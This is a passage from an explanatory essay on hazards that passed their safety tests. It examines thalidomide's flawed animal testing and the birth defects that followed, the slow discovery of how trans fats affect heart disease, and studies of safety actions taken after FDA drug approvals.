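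The researchers defined sleep as half the normal activity, or about 3 ml of hydrogen a minute. They did not check this definition against sleeping mice, and Ruthenberg says it is almost impossible to get eight mice in one cage to sleep at once. Four sleeping mice and four active ones would have met the definition, and so would eight mice awake but half as restless as usual.

They compared thalidomide with five sedatives already in use. The last column of this table is the lethal dose divided by the sedative dose, so a higher number suggests a safer drug.

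| Drug | Smallest dose that produced "sleep" (mg/kg) | Dose that killed half the mice (mg/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 100 | over 5,000 | over 50 |
| Sodium bromide | 500 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Valamin | 50 | 725 | 14.5 |
| Doriden | 75 | 600 | 8 |
| Luminal (a barbiturate) | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Methylpentynol | 150 | 750 | 5 |

A dose of 5,000 mg/kg would be 350 grams for a person weighing 70 kg. Even at that dose, thalidomide also failed to anaesthetise the mice, whereas large doses of the other drugs did. Thalidomide calmed mice at 100 mg/kg but did little more at fifty times that dose, so someone should have asked whether the extra drug was reaching the blood.

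Thalidomide barely dissolves in water. *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) points out that the researchers never measured how much of the drug entered the animals' blood or tissues. They knew its poor solubility might explain the results, but asserted without evidence that it was also extremely non-toxic.

George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, was more careful. In a 1960 paper he confirmed that the drug seemed harmless to animals, but warned that they might be absorbing too little of it. He had no way to measure absorption. Some months after those experiments, he found that thalidomide was highly toxic to mice when it was finely ground and mixed with sugar solution. Grünenthal had just begun selling this form as a sedative syrup for children.

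Later estimates of the lethal dose vary widely. *Renaissance of Phoenix Drug Thalidomide* gives about 2,000 mg/kg for mice and 113 mg/kg for rats, both by mouth. The rat figure is hard to reconcile with Grünenthal's report that rats and three other species tolerated 100–500 mg/kg for 30 days. Differences in how researchers prepared the drug probably explain much of the gap.

The mouse test correctly indicated that thalidomide tablets would rarely kill anyone at once, even in an overdose. Time's *Medicine*, a news report from the period, reported that 188 people had survived deliberate overdoses of the drug. Grünenthal went much further and advertised it as completely harmless.

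### A worked example of selection error

A search for drugs with no lethal dose can go wrong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 substances that calm mice and keeps only those that kill no mice even at 5,000 mg/kg.

| Kind of substance | Candidates | Show no lethal dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless even when fully absorbed | 10 | 10 |
| Poisonous and well absorbed | 940 | 0 |
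| Poisonous, but mice absorb too little to die | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |

Only 10 of the 60 substances that pass are harmless, and the other 50 are poisons that mice hardly absorb. The test is still useful because it raises the share of harmless substances from 1% to 17%, but it also raises the share of poorly absorbed poisons from 5% to 83%. Both shares grow by the same factor because the test does not distinguish between them.

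More mice would not change these counts, and neither would larger doses if the gut absorbed no more of the drug. The company needs a different kind of test, such as measuring the drug in the blood or grinding it more finely, as Somers did. If such a test exposed all 50 poisons, only the 10 harmless substances would remain.

Suppose that 2% of each kind of substance harms embryos at doses that adults tolerate. We would expect 20 such substances among the original 1,000 and 1.2 among the 60 that pass. The share is 2% in both groups, so the search does not make such harm more common among the substances it selects.

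On this view, thalidomide's reputation for safety was a selection error and the birth defects were an incidental hazard. But the reputation made the defects more common, because doctors felt free to give pregnant women a sedative that seemed perfectly safe.

### The fuller tests of meprobamate

Grünenthal's tests were superficial even by the standards of the day. Botting summarises the much more thorough work that F. M. Berger did on another sedative, meprobamate, before describing it in 1954. Berger measured its acute toxicity in rats, mice and monkeys, and gave dogs a gram a day for 60 to 75 days while checking their blood and kidneys. He also found about a tenth of the drug unchanged in urine and a much larger share in altered forms, so the body had clearly absorbed it.

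Berger's longest experiment lasted 15 months and used five groups of 20 male and female rats. Two groups served as controls, and the other three ate food containing 0.5%, 1% or 2% meprobamate. He mated the rats in the twelfth week and examined their newborn pups for abnormalities. He found no differences between the treated groups and the controls.

The suppliers of thalidomide later argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals at the time. Botting regards meprobamate, which was tested that way, as proof that this was false, but one example shows only that such a test was possible, not that it was usual. Kim and Scialli (2011), in *Thalidomide*, explain that toxicologists then chose tests to investigate particular suspicions instead of working through a standard list. A company was therefore unlikely to discover that its drug caused birth defects unless someone there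 had thought of the possibility.

### Nerve damage and Frances Kelsey's doubts

Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in late 1957 as Contergan, which people could buy without a prescription. By 1960 the drug was bringing in almost half of Grünenthal's revenue. Companies eventually distributed thalidomide in 46 countries, according to the Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018).

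The first harm doctors noticed was nerve damage. From April 1959 they and pharmacists told Grünenthal about patients with cold or tingling hands and feet. That October a neurologist, Voss, asked the company about three patients who had taken the drug for a year, and it replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". In April 1960 Mückter wrote in an internal document that "everything must be done" to avoid a prescription requirement, because so much of the company's income came from over-the-counter sales. Doctors had linked the drug to at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage by the end of May 1961, when Grünenthal moved to make the drug prescription-only.

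The early clinical trials had been too short to reveal this damage, so perhaps nobody knew of it in 1957. By 1960 the company knew and was denying it. Requiring prescriptions earlier would probably have reduced the number of birth defects but not prevented them all. Sweden required prescriptions from the start, and more than 100 Swedish children were still born with deformed limbs.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". The colleague who reviewed the animal work questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed.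 Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, was struck by "the very unusual claim" that thalidomide had no lethal dose. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes him as writing, "No other substance can make that claim."

Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days, so Kelsey and her colleagues repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who described nerve damage in four patients who had taken thalidomide. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, up to nine months might injure a foetus. She asked for evidence that the drug was safe throughout pregnancy, but Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

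Merrell's representative told Frances Kelsey that so many people had used the drug that any problem would already have been noticed. Hayhurst had defended leaded petrol in the same way in 1925. The argument was just as weak for thalidomide, because European doctors had been seeing deformed babies for about two years without connecting them to the drug.

Kelsey had not suspected that the drug caused missing limbs, and the news from Germany greatly surprised her. In Wentworth's example of the fusion generator, nobody thinks to ask the crucial question. Kelsey only had to notice the more general problem that nobody had shown the drug to be safe in pregnancy, and the law let her hold up the application until Merrell did so.

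Merrell had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. The FDA later learned of about 17 affected children in the United States, roughly half of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician who tested the drug for Merrell, delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of thalidomide. But Merrell's medical director wrote the article published under Nulsen's name in 1961, which discussed the drug's use mainly in the last three months of pregnancy. Careful records from Nulsen's practice might have exposed the danger before anyone else discovered it.

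### How doctors traced the birth defects

The babies' most striking defect was phocomelia, a previously extremely rare condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing and the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar limb defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He had never seen a case at the hospital before. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken. McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it on 13 June and told the distributor's local representatives, but their report did not reach London until 21 November.

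In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated by August 1961 that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg and at least a hundred times as common in some other towns. He was sure the defects had a single cause, but one parent who listed ten drugs taken during pregnancy did not mention Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. Another paediatrician, Weicker, found that five of 20 mothers had taken it, but he dismissed the link because he wrongly believed that Americans were using thalidomide widely without any such births. Kelsey said that a letter from the German company had given this impression.

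The James Lind Library's *thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* reports that Lenz began to suspect the drug because of a mother who had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. In November Weicker checked his records again and found 34 mothers who had taken it. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November, a newspaper published his suspicions on the 26th, and the company withdrew Contergan within a day. Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* says the British distributor withdrew the drug on 2 December, but the British government issued no formal warning until May 1962.

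McBride wrote in *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had several severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of all babies had any abnormality. Some experts still doubted the link. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some mothers who took the drug had healthy children, and some who said they had not taken it had affected children.

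Many children exposed to thalidomide were born healthy because of when their mothers took it. Edelgard Nowack's 1965 study, translated in *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014), found precise dates in 82 of 945 case records. For each defect, she looked for the range of days in which the mothers of affected children had taken the drug.

| Defect | Days after the start of the last period |
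|---|---|
| Missing outer ears | 34–38 |
| Missing arms | 38–43 |
| Shortened arms | 38–49 |
| Shortened legs | 40–47 |
| Thumbs with three segments | 46–50 |

A few cases fell outside these ranges, mostly where conception had been unusually late or the mother's memory was uncertain. Overall, the sensitive period ran from day 34 to day 50, or about 20 to 36 days after fertilisation. A woman who started taking the drug later could have a healthy child, so Merrell's study of late pregnancy could not have detected the danger. Some of the mothers who denied taking thalidomide had probably taken it in mixtures whose labels did not name it.

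Kim and Scialli estimate that about 10,000 children were born with phocomelia. Kelsey thought nobody knew how many other pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. The first affected child was born in December 1956, before Contergan went on sale, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples. The disaster went on for nearly five years before anyone explained it. New cases fell rapidly once the drug was off the market.

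### What pregnant animals would have shown

Grünenthal did not give thalidomide to any pregnant animals in its original safety tests, so it would have missed the birth defects whichever species it used. Some accounts give the impression that the drug passed animal tests for birth defects. *Beyond Body Weight*, for instance, blames the disaster on the resistance of the rodents used in the original tests. The rodents' resistance matters only for judging what a test on pregnant animals would have found.

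Botting, who writes in defence of animal research, has no doubt that a test of the day would have found thalidomide's harm. After the drug's withdrawal, Somers gave it to pregnant rabbits and reported by April 1962 that their young had shortened front legs. The dose was 150 mg/kg, but the peak concentration in the rabbits' blood was only three times that in people taking normal doses, and 30 mg/kg later produced the same defects. By 1989 researchers had found birth defects from thalidomide in 17 species of mammal.

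*Are animal models predictive for humans?* argues that animal tests would probably not have prevented the thalidomide disaster. It quotes the toxicologist James Schardein, who reviewed experiments on about 10 strains of rats, 15 strains of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits, eight species of primates and other animals, and concluded that thalidomide had caused birth defects "only occasionally". Unlike a company in 1956, the people who ran these experiments already knew what to look for.

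Botting's count of 17 species also comes from Schardein, writing with a colleague. The two findings are compatible because the count includes any species in which thalidomide has ever caused defects, even if most experiments on that species found none. The count is therefore a poor guide to the chance that one test on one strain would have detected the harm.

Mice would have been a poor choice of test animal. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that they did not develop the classic defects even at 4,000 mg/kg, whereas 0.5 mg/kg can be enough in humans. In *Tumour-incidence in progeny of thalidomide-treated mice*, researchers injected female mice with 7.5 mg a day from before mating until they gave birth, and none of these females had malformed young. The researchers thought the mice were probably insensitive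 to the drug but wanted others to repeat the test with oral doses. They were right to want this, because Somers had found that injected thalidomide tends to stay at the injection site.

Researchers disagree most about rats. Botting cites a 1962 experiment in which thalidomide caused malformations in Sprague Dawley rats. Kim and Scialli describe the same strain as resistant, and Ruthenberg cites a 1977 study that found no malformations in rodents.

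Much of this disagreement comes from counting different kinds of harm. Rats given thalidomide rarely give birth to pups with the shortened limbs seen in children. More often the embryo dies and the mother's body reabsorbs it. In the two years after the drug's withdrawal, about 20 papers reported smaller litters and traces of lost embryos in treated rats.

Faulty methods explain some of the remaining negative results. Rats usually give birth at night and eat deformed pups, so a researcher who arrives in the morning may find only healthy ones. The 1962 experimenters detected twice as many skeletal defects when they stained the bones. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in mildly alkaline solutions, and some researchers probably gave their animals only inactive breakdown products. But some differences between species are real, because thalidomide acts by binding to a protein called cereblon,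 whose structure differs between rodents and humans. Botting therefore goes too far in assuming that when experiments conflict, the negative ones are wrong.

If Grünenthal had copied Berger's test of meprobamate, it would have mated treated rats and examined the pups after birth. It would probably have seen mostly normal pups in smaller litters. A cautious researcher would have investigated further, but Grünenthal, which ignored reports of nerve damage, might well have blamed the smaller litters on the high dose.

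Rabbits would have given a much clearer warning, and Grünenthal already had some, because it had used them in its 30-day toxicity test. The Society of Toxicology estimates that a single 50 mg dose in the sensitive period can cause defects in up to half of human pregnancies. If pregnant rabbits were affected as often, the chance of seeing at least one affected litter among five would be

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

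Even if only one litter in five were affected, the chance of detecting the harm would be 67%. A test small enough for any drug company to run would therefore probably have revealed the harm, if the company had used rabbits and dosed them on the right days.

After the disaster, British experts drew up guidelines that called for tests on both a rodent and the rabbit, with doses throughout pregnancy and staining of the skeletons. Botting is almost certainly right that these tests would have caught thalidomide, but the experts designed them with thalidomide in mind. Kim and Scialli doubt whether routinely testing a second species has made the results more reliable. A drug that harms human embryos but not those of rats or rabbits could still pass these tests.

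## Trans fats and how long a slow, common harm stays hidden

William McBride suspected thalidomide after only three babies were born deformed. Trans fats, which food makers sold in growing quantities from 1911, have killed far more people, yet researchers did not establish the danger until the early 1990s. The victims died of heart disease, which was already common, and the measurements people used to judge fats made trans fats look healthy.

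### Why food makers chose partly hardened oil

Fats consist mainly of fatty acids, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. In a saturated fatty acid, the carbons hold as much hydrogen as they can. The chain is straight, so neighbouring chains pack together into a solid. An unsaturated fatty acid has at least one double bond between carbons. In vegetable oils, the two hydrogens at a double bond normally sit on the same side of the chain. This arrangement, called cis, bends the chain and keeps the oil liquid. In a trans fatty acid, the hydrogens sit on opposite sides, so the chain is nearly straight.

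Gurr (1996), in *Dietary fatty acids with trans unsaturation*, gives the melting points of three fatty acids with chains of the same length:

| Fatty acid | Double bond | Melting point |
|---|---|---|
| Oleic | One, cis | 13.2 °C |
| Elaidic | One, trans | 44.0 °C |
| Stearic | None (saturated) | 69.6 °C |

To harden an oil, manufacturers heat it to about 180 °C in a closed tank with hydrogen gas and a nickel catalyst. Hydrogen turns some of the oil's double bonds into single bonds, while others open and re-form, changing from cis to trans. If the reaction ran to completion, the fat would contain almost no trans bonds, but it would be fully saturated and far too hard to spread. Manufacturers therefore stop early, which is why the process is called partial hydrogenation.

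The German chemist Wilhelm Normann developed the process for hardening oil in 1901. Procter & Gamble began selling hardened cottonseed oil as Crisco ten years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rise and fall of trans fat*. The product did well on everything a baker could measure. It turned rancid slowly, survived repeated heating and cost much less than many animal fats, according to *Shining the Spotlight on Trans Fats* from Harvard's Nutrition Source. It also had no flavour of its own. The food scientist Tom Brenna says in Science News' *How trans fats oozed into our diet and out again* that frosting made with lard tastes of lard, whereas hardened vegetable oil "just gives you mouthfeel".

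From the late 1950s, another selling point of margarine was that it had less saturated fat than butter. Health advocates were urging people to eat less saturated fat because it raises cholesterol. In the Los Angeles Times' *Results of Margarine Study Downplayed* (1990), the director of the margarine makers' association said a tablespoon of butter had 7 g of saturated fat and a tablespoon of margarine had 2 g.

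In the 1980s, campaigners pressed American companies to stop using beef fat and tropical oils such as palm oil. KASU's *The Forgotten Fascinating Saga of Crisco* (2012) reports that in 1986 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, called Burger King's switch to partially hydrogenated oil "a great boon". *Palm oil and health* says that such campaigns increased how much trans fat people ate, and that tropical oils were also competing with American soya oil.

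Judging fats by their saturated content favoured trans bonds. A manufacturer could make a solid fat from vegetable oil using either saturated or trans chains, and only the saturated ones counted against the product. The harm was therefore a selection error, as with the confectioner's glaze. But this way of judging fats does not explain the first decades of sales, when manufacturers chose the fat for its texture and price.

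### Early warnings and two reassuring reviews

Fred Kummerow, a biochemist at the University of Illinois, reported in 1957 finding trans fatty acids in the organs and arteries of people who had died. This showed that the body stored them, but not that they did damage. His later experiments on pigs suggested that they did.

CSPI's *Artificial Trans Fat* says that preliminary studies of animals and people in the 1970s and 1980s also suggested a link with heart disease. But the FDA commissioned reviews in 1976 and 1985, and both concluded that the evidence as a whole indicated no harm.

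The reviewers had little evidence, so "unknown" would have been a fairer verdict than "not harmful". According to Gurr, who wrote his own review in 1982, most of the early research used animals, and the few results on blood fats and artery disease were inconclusive. IFT's *Translating Nutrition Innovation into Practice* adds that while sales of margarine and shortening were growing fast, nobody published a clinical study that challenged the assumption that trans fats had no harmful effect on blood fats.

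Some researchers also misclassified hardened vegetable fats. *Analysis of 26 Studies of the Impact of Coconut Oil* explains that they often counted margarine and shortening as saturated fats because both are solid at room temperature. Any damage from trans fat in those studies would have looked like damage from saturated fat.

### The feeding trial of 1990

Kleis, in *Wageningen discovery prevented many heart attacks*, traces the decisive experiment to the 1980s, when the Dutch Heart Foundation asked Martijn Katan, a researcher at Wageningen, which fatty acids margarines contained. The foundation recommended diet margarines, and an article in the *British Medical Journal* had warned about trans fats. Katan found no trans fats in the diet margarines but a lot in cheap hard margarines and frying fats. Most experts assumed these fats were harmless, but nobody knew, and Katan did not have the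 money to test them until 1987.

Katan and his doctoral student Ronald Mensink recruited 34 women and 25 men, mostly in their twenties. Everyone ate three diets for three weeks each, in random order. The diets were identical except for 10% of their energy, which came from oleic acid, trans fatty acids or saturated fatty acids. Because the researchers compared each person's results across the three diets, lasting differences between people, such as their genes, could not explain the results. *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology* notes that the researchers left no gap between diets because their earlier work suggested that cholesterol levels settle within two weeks.

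They measured two kinds of cholesterol separately. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol that can build up in artery walls. People with more LDL have more heart disease, while people with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have less. The first two columns of figures below give the average levels in millimoles per litre, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | LDL + HDL | LDL ÷ HDL |
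|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oleic acid | 2.67 | 1.42 | 4.09 | 1.88 |
| Trans fat | 3.04 | 1.25 | 4.29 | 2.43 |
| Saturated fat | 3.14 | 1.42 | 4.56 | 2.21 |

LDL and HDL together make up most of a person's total cholesterol. Compared with oleic acid, trans fat raised their sum by 0.20 and saturated fat raised it by 0.47, so a researcher who measured only the total would have judged trans fat less than half as bad as saturated fat. Trans fat also lowered HDL, which is a bad sign, but in the total that drop offset part of the rise in LDL. The ratio of LDL to HDL rose by 0.55 with trans fat and by 0.33 with saturated fat, so by that measure trans fat looked considerably worse.

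Katan could hardly believe the figures and asked Mensink whether he had switched anything around. Mensink had already checked them ten times.

Even judging a fat by its effect on LDL alone could mislead researchers. *Effects of different forms of dietary hydrogenated fats on serum lipoprotein cholesterol*, a later trial, found that people who ate stick margarine instead of butter had 5% less LDL, which made margarine look like the better choice, but also 6% less HDL. Mensink, Zock and colleagues (2003) note in *Effects of dietary fatty acids and carbohydrates on the ratio of serum* that researchers had traditionally judged fats by LDL, although the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL is a more specific marker of heart disease.

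Counting only saturated fat was even more misleading. According to *Trans fatty acids and blood lipids*, trans fat raises the ratio of LDL to HDL twice as much as the same amount of saturated fat. A tablespoon of margarine could contain 2.4 g of trans fat as well as its 2 g of saturated fat. If each gram of trans fat counts double, the margarine scores 2 + 2 × 2.4 = 6.8, almost the same as butter's 7. Butter also contains a little trans fat, so it would still score slightly worse, but most of margarine's apparent advantage disappears.

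### Was the dose too high?

Within days, American critics objected that Mensink and Katan had fed people far too much trans fat. David Kritchevsky, of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, told the Los Angeles Times that the dose was four times the average American intake and that with normal amounts "nothing would have happened". The margarine makers' association repeated that butter had more saturated fat.

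*Dietary trans fatty acids* (1994) tested Kritchevsky's prediction. The researchers gave 29 men and 29 women each of four diets for six weeks. LDL was 6.0% higher than on a diet high in oleic acid when trans fat supplied 3.8% of energy, and 7.8% higher when it supplied 6.6%. The lower dose was within the range Americans commonly ate, so Kritchevsky was wrong about LDL. But HDL hardly changed, which made the Dutch finding that trans fat lowers HDL less certain.

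Later trials made the estimates more precise. In the *Correction* to their review of about 40 studies, Brouwer, Wanders and Katan (2010) estimate that each 1% of energy from industrial trans fat in place of cis unsaturated fat raises LDL by 0.045 mmol per litre. At 3% of energy, roughly the American average in 1990, the increase would be about 0.14 mmol per litre, or 5 mg per decilitre.

Another critic, Carl Orringer of the University of Michigan, accepted the finding but thought the effect too small to matter. "I have a hard time getting very excited about this," he said, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Study finds vegetable oil in margarine elevates levels of cholesterol*. Mensink and Katan had estimated that replacing all the trans fat in the American diet with a fat such as olive oil would lower LDL by only 4 mg per decilitre and raise HDL by 2. Orringer's view was reasonable for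 a single patient, but nearly everyone ate the fat, and heart disease was the leading cause of death.

### Why rare harms are easier to detect than common ones

Suppose a limb defect normally affects one birth in 100,000, and a new drug causes it in one in five exposed pregnancies. Without the drug, a hospital with 3,000 births a year would see a case about once every 33 years. The chance of three unrelated cases in a given five weeks is about one in 250 million, so a doctor who sees three can be almost certain they have a common cause.

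Suppose that people who eat little trans fat have five heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, and that eating a lot of it raises the risk by 21%, the increase in coronary heart disease that WHO's *Trans fat* (2024) gives for a high intake. A doctor with 2,000 patients, half of whom eat a lot of trans fat, should expect about 11 heart attacks a year, compared with 10 if none did. Chance alone often moves the count by three in either direction.

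| | Limb defect | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual risk | 1 in 100,000 births | 5 in 1,000 people a year |
| Risk with the product | 1 in 5 births | 6.05 in 1,000 people a year |
| Chance that the product caused a given user's case | Over 99.99% | 17% |

To detect the extra heart attacks, researchers have to compare large groups. If the yearly risks in two equal groups are p₁ and p₂, a study has an 80% chance of finding the difference, by the usual statistical standard, when the number of person-years in each group is about

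7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

With yearly heart attack risks of 0.005 and 0.00605, the study needs about 79,000 person-years per group. Researchers could get this by following a total of 20,000 people for eight years, and about 870 of them would have heart attacks. This assumes the researchers know exactly what each person eats. If mistakes about people's diets halve the apparent difference in risk, they need to follow about 75,000 people for the same eight years.

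The harm that is harder to detect can still be the larger one. If ten million people ate that much trans fat, it would cause 10,500 extra heart attacks every year, about as many as all the children born with phocomelia because of thalidomide. The patients' doctors would have no reason to suspect margarine, and slow harms from using AI could go unnoticed in the same way.

A small study can find a weak sign of such an effect without showing that it matters. *Trans-fatty acid intake in relation to serum lipid concentrations in adult men* (1992) examined 748 men and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.09 between trans fat and their cholesterol levels. Squaring these correlations shows that trans fat accounted for less than 1% of the variation in cholesterol levels between the men.

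### The cohort studies and their critics

A large enough study had been under way since 1976, when Harvard researchers began following American nurses and asking about their health and habits. In 1993 Walter Willett and colleagues reported on 85,095 of the women, who had described their diets in 1980. Over eight years, 431 of them had heart attacks or died of coronary heart disease. The 20% of women who ate the most trans fat had a 50% higher risk than the 20% who ate the least, after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking and other differences. A longer follow-up in 1997, with 939 cases, also found a strong link, as did a Finnish study of about 22,000 male smokers.

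One objection was that nobody could measure trans fat intake well. Gurr lists estimates of average American consumption from 3.4 to 12.8 g a day, depending on the method. But measurement errors unrelated to later heart disease usually make the link between trans fats and heart disease look weaker, so they are a poor explanation for the link researchers found.

A more serious objection was that the nurses had chosen their own diets. Doctors advised people at risk of heart disease to switch to margarine, which could make margarine look dangerous even if it was harmless. Willett and colleagues had anticipated this and left out women who already had heart disease, diabetes or high cholesterol. When they looked only at women who had eaten about the same amount of margarine for ten years, the link became stronger. They still could not rule out that other differences between the women explained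 it.

In 1995 an expert panel still called the evidence on trans fat and heart disease inconclusive and asked for more human trials. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* reports that the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies largely financed, had commissioned the panel, and that other scientists strongly disagreed with it. That year the American Heart Association began letting manufacturers put its healthy-heart mark on margarines that contained trans fat.

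The panel undervalued how the two kinds of study supported each other. In the feeding trials, researchers controlled what people ate but measured only their blood, while in the cohort studies they counted heart attacks but did not control diets. Because the two kinds of study had different weaknesses, critics needed a separate explanation for each finding of harm. The cohort studies look even more important now, because drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, which makes a change in HDL weaker evidence than it seemed in 1990.

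The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Singapore Receives Award from World Health Organization for Efforts in Trans-Fat Elimination* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2025) cites a review of 19 studies with nearly a million participants, in which an extra 2 g of trans fat a day was associated with a 6% higher risk of death from cardiovascular disease. That is a much smaller effect than the 1993 figure might suggest.

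### Labels that said zero

In 2003, the FDA ordered companies to list trans fat on food labels by 2006. Alice Lichtenstein, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University, told Science News she doubted customers used the information, but said companies realised that a zero on the label would make their products look better.

The rule let companies declare zero trans fat on the label if a serving contained less than 0.5 g, and KASU reports that Crisco's makers changed the recipe to get below that level. Suppose a manufacturer cut the trans fat in a 14 g tablespoon of shortening from 1.6 g to 0.49 g. It would have removed 69% of the trans fat but could declare zero. Someone who ate five such servings, each labeled as zero, would take in 2.45 g, more than the 2.2 g daily limit that the World Health Organization (WHO) sets for a 2,000-calorie diet.

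Rounding makes sense when tiny amounts are hard to measure or don't matter, but feeding trials have found no threshold below which trans fat stops affecting cholesterol, and people eat many servings a day. The label still did a lot of good, because most manufacturers had to make large cuts to list zero.

### Bans and their results

Denmark set a stricter limit from 2004, allowing no more than 2 g of industrial trans fat per 100 g of fat, whatever the serving size. The 0.49 g in that tablespoon of shortening works out to 3.5 g per 100 g, which is over that limit. New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants from 2007. In 2015 the FDA ruled that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave companies three years to remove them. The European Union's limit, the same as Denmark's, took full effect in 2021.

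Lurie notes in *Peter's memo* that heart disease fell in Denmark after the ban, but it was also falling in other rich countries, so a comparison is more informative. A 2017 study compared New York State counties that had restricted trans fat in restaurants with similar counties that had not. Three or more years after the restrictions began, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen 6.2% further in the counties with restrictions. The counties may have differed in other ways, but a difference of that size is plausible given what the cohort studies found.

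Blood tests confirm that people ate less trans fat. Ingredients Insight's *Trim the fat* reports that levels among New Yorkers fell by 57% in ten years. The city's ban cannot explain the whole drop, because government researchers found a 58% drop among white adults across the United States between 2000 and 2009, when most places had no ban.

In 2018 WHO called for the world to eliminate industrial trans fat by the end of 2023. The world missed that target, but WHO's *Countdown to 2023* counted 53 countries with the policies it recommends, covering 3.7 billion people. It estimated these policies could prevent about 183,000 deaths a year, two-thirds of the original total. Resolve to Save Lives' *Enforcing Trans Fat Policies* (2026) counts 54 countries with such policies and says regulations of some kind now protect more than 4 billion people in 68 countries. Those countries account for about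 70% of deaths from trans fat, short of the 90% that WHO wanted by the end of 2025.

Many of these rules are weakly enforced. Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation that works with WHO, says that few of the low- and middle-income countries that have adopted rules since 2018 have gained the full benefit. The standard laboratory test needs costly equipment and trained staff, and many governments have no system for acting on a bad result. WHO certifies countries that can show they have eliminated the fat. The total reached 11 when it added Portugal and the United Arab Emirates (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026).

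### When the hazard stopped being unknown

Trans fat was an unknown hazard when Crisco went on sale in 1911. Nobody had suggested how it might damage the heart, and nobody could have measured its effect on LDL and HDL. From 1957 it was a suspected hazard that hardly anyone tested. After the nurses' study in 1993 it was a known hazard, but companies could legally use it in American food for another 25 years.

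Only the first of these periods was clearly unavoidable. Mensink and Katan needed nine weeks and 59 volunteers, and laboratories could routinely measure HDL by the late 1970s. Someone could probably have run their trial a decade earlier, before campaigners persuaded restaurants to switch. Confirming that the fat caused heart attacks would still have taken years and tens of thousands of people.

Hundreds of millions of people ate trans fat over eighty years and many died of its effects, but ordinary use did not reveal the harm. Researchers found it by measuring something the usual tests left out and then counting heart attacks in a group large enough to show the difference. This supports Wentworth's view that customer feedback can miss a serious fault. The institutional explanation better fits the delay after 1993. In 2009 Kummerow petitioned the FDA to ban trans fat. He received no answer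 and sued the agency in 2013, when he was 98.

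## How often products that pass their tests turn out harmful

People remember leaded petrol, thalidomide and trans fats because they did so much damage. Hardly anyone writes about the many products that passed their tests and caused no trouble, so the famous cases give little idea of how often tested products turn out harmful. To estimate that rate, researchers need a list of products chosen without regard to how they turned out. New medicines are a good place to start because the FDA keeps dated records of approvals and later safety warnings.

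### New medicines in the United States

Nicholas Downing, a doctor in Boston, and his colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Their study appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017. After a median of 11.7 years, 32% of the medicines had run into a safety problem that led the agency to act, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. The agency and the manufacturers took 123 actions in all:

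- 3 withdrawals from the market
- 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 safety communications, which are public notices about a risk

The first problem typically took 4.2 years to appear. Patient Care Online reports that the three withdrawals came 3.4, 4.7 and 5.4 years after approval. The withdrawn drugs were Bextra, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and severe skin reactions; Zelnorm, a bowel medicine linked to heart attacks and strokes; and Raptiva, a psoriasis treatment linked to a rare brain infection.

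The delay is unsurprising because most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A harm that strikes one patient in 5,000 would injure about 200 people among a million users, but even in a trial where 1,000 patients took the drug, it would have only an 18% chance of appearing.

A newer and larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure. It followed 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 130 of them, or 23%, had a safety-related action after approval. Newer medicines seem to have done somewhat better. Of those approved before new safety powers took effect in March 2008, 21% had an action within five years, compared with 14% of those approved later, though chance could just about explain the difference. For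 39 of the 130 medicines, the first action came more than five years after approval.

The rate depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, and *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases. Both include ordinary changes to label warnings in their counts.

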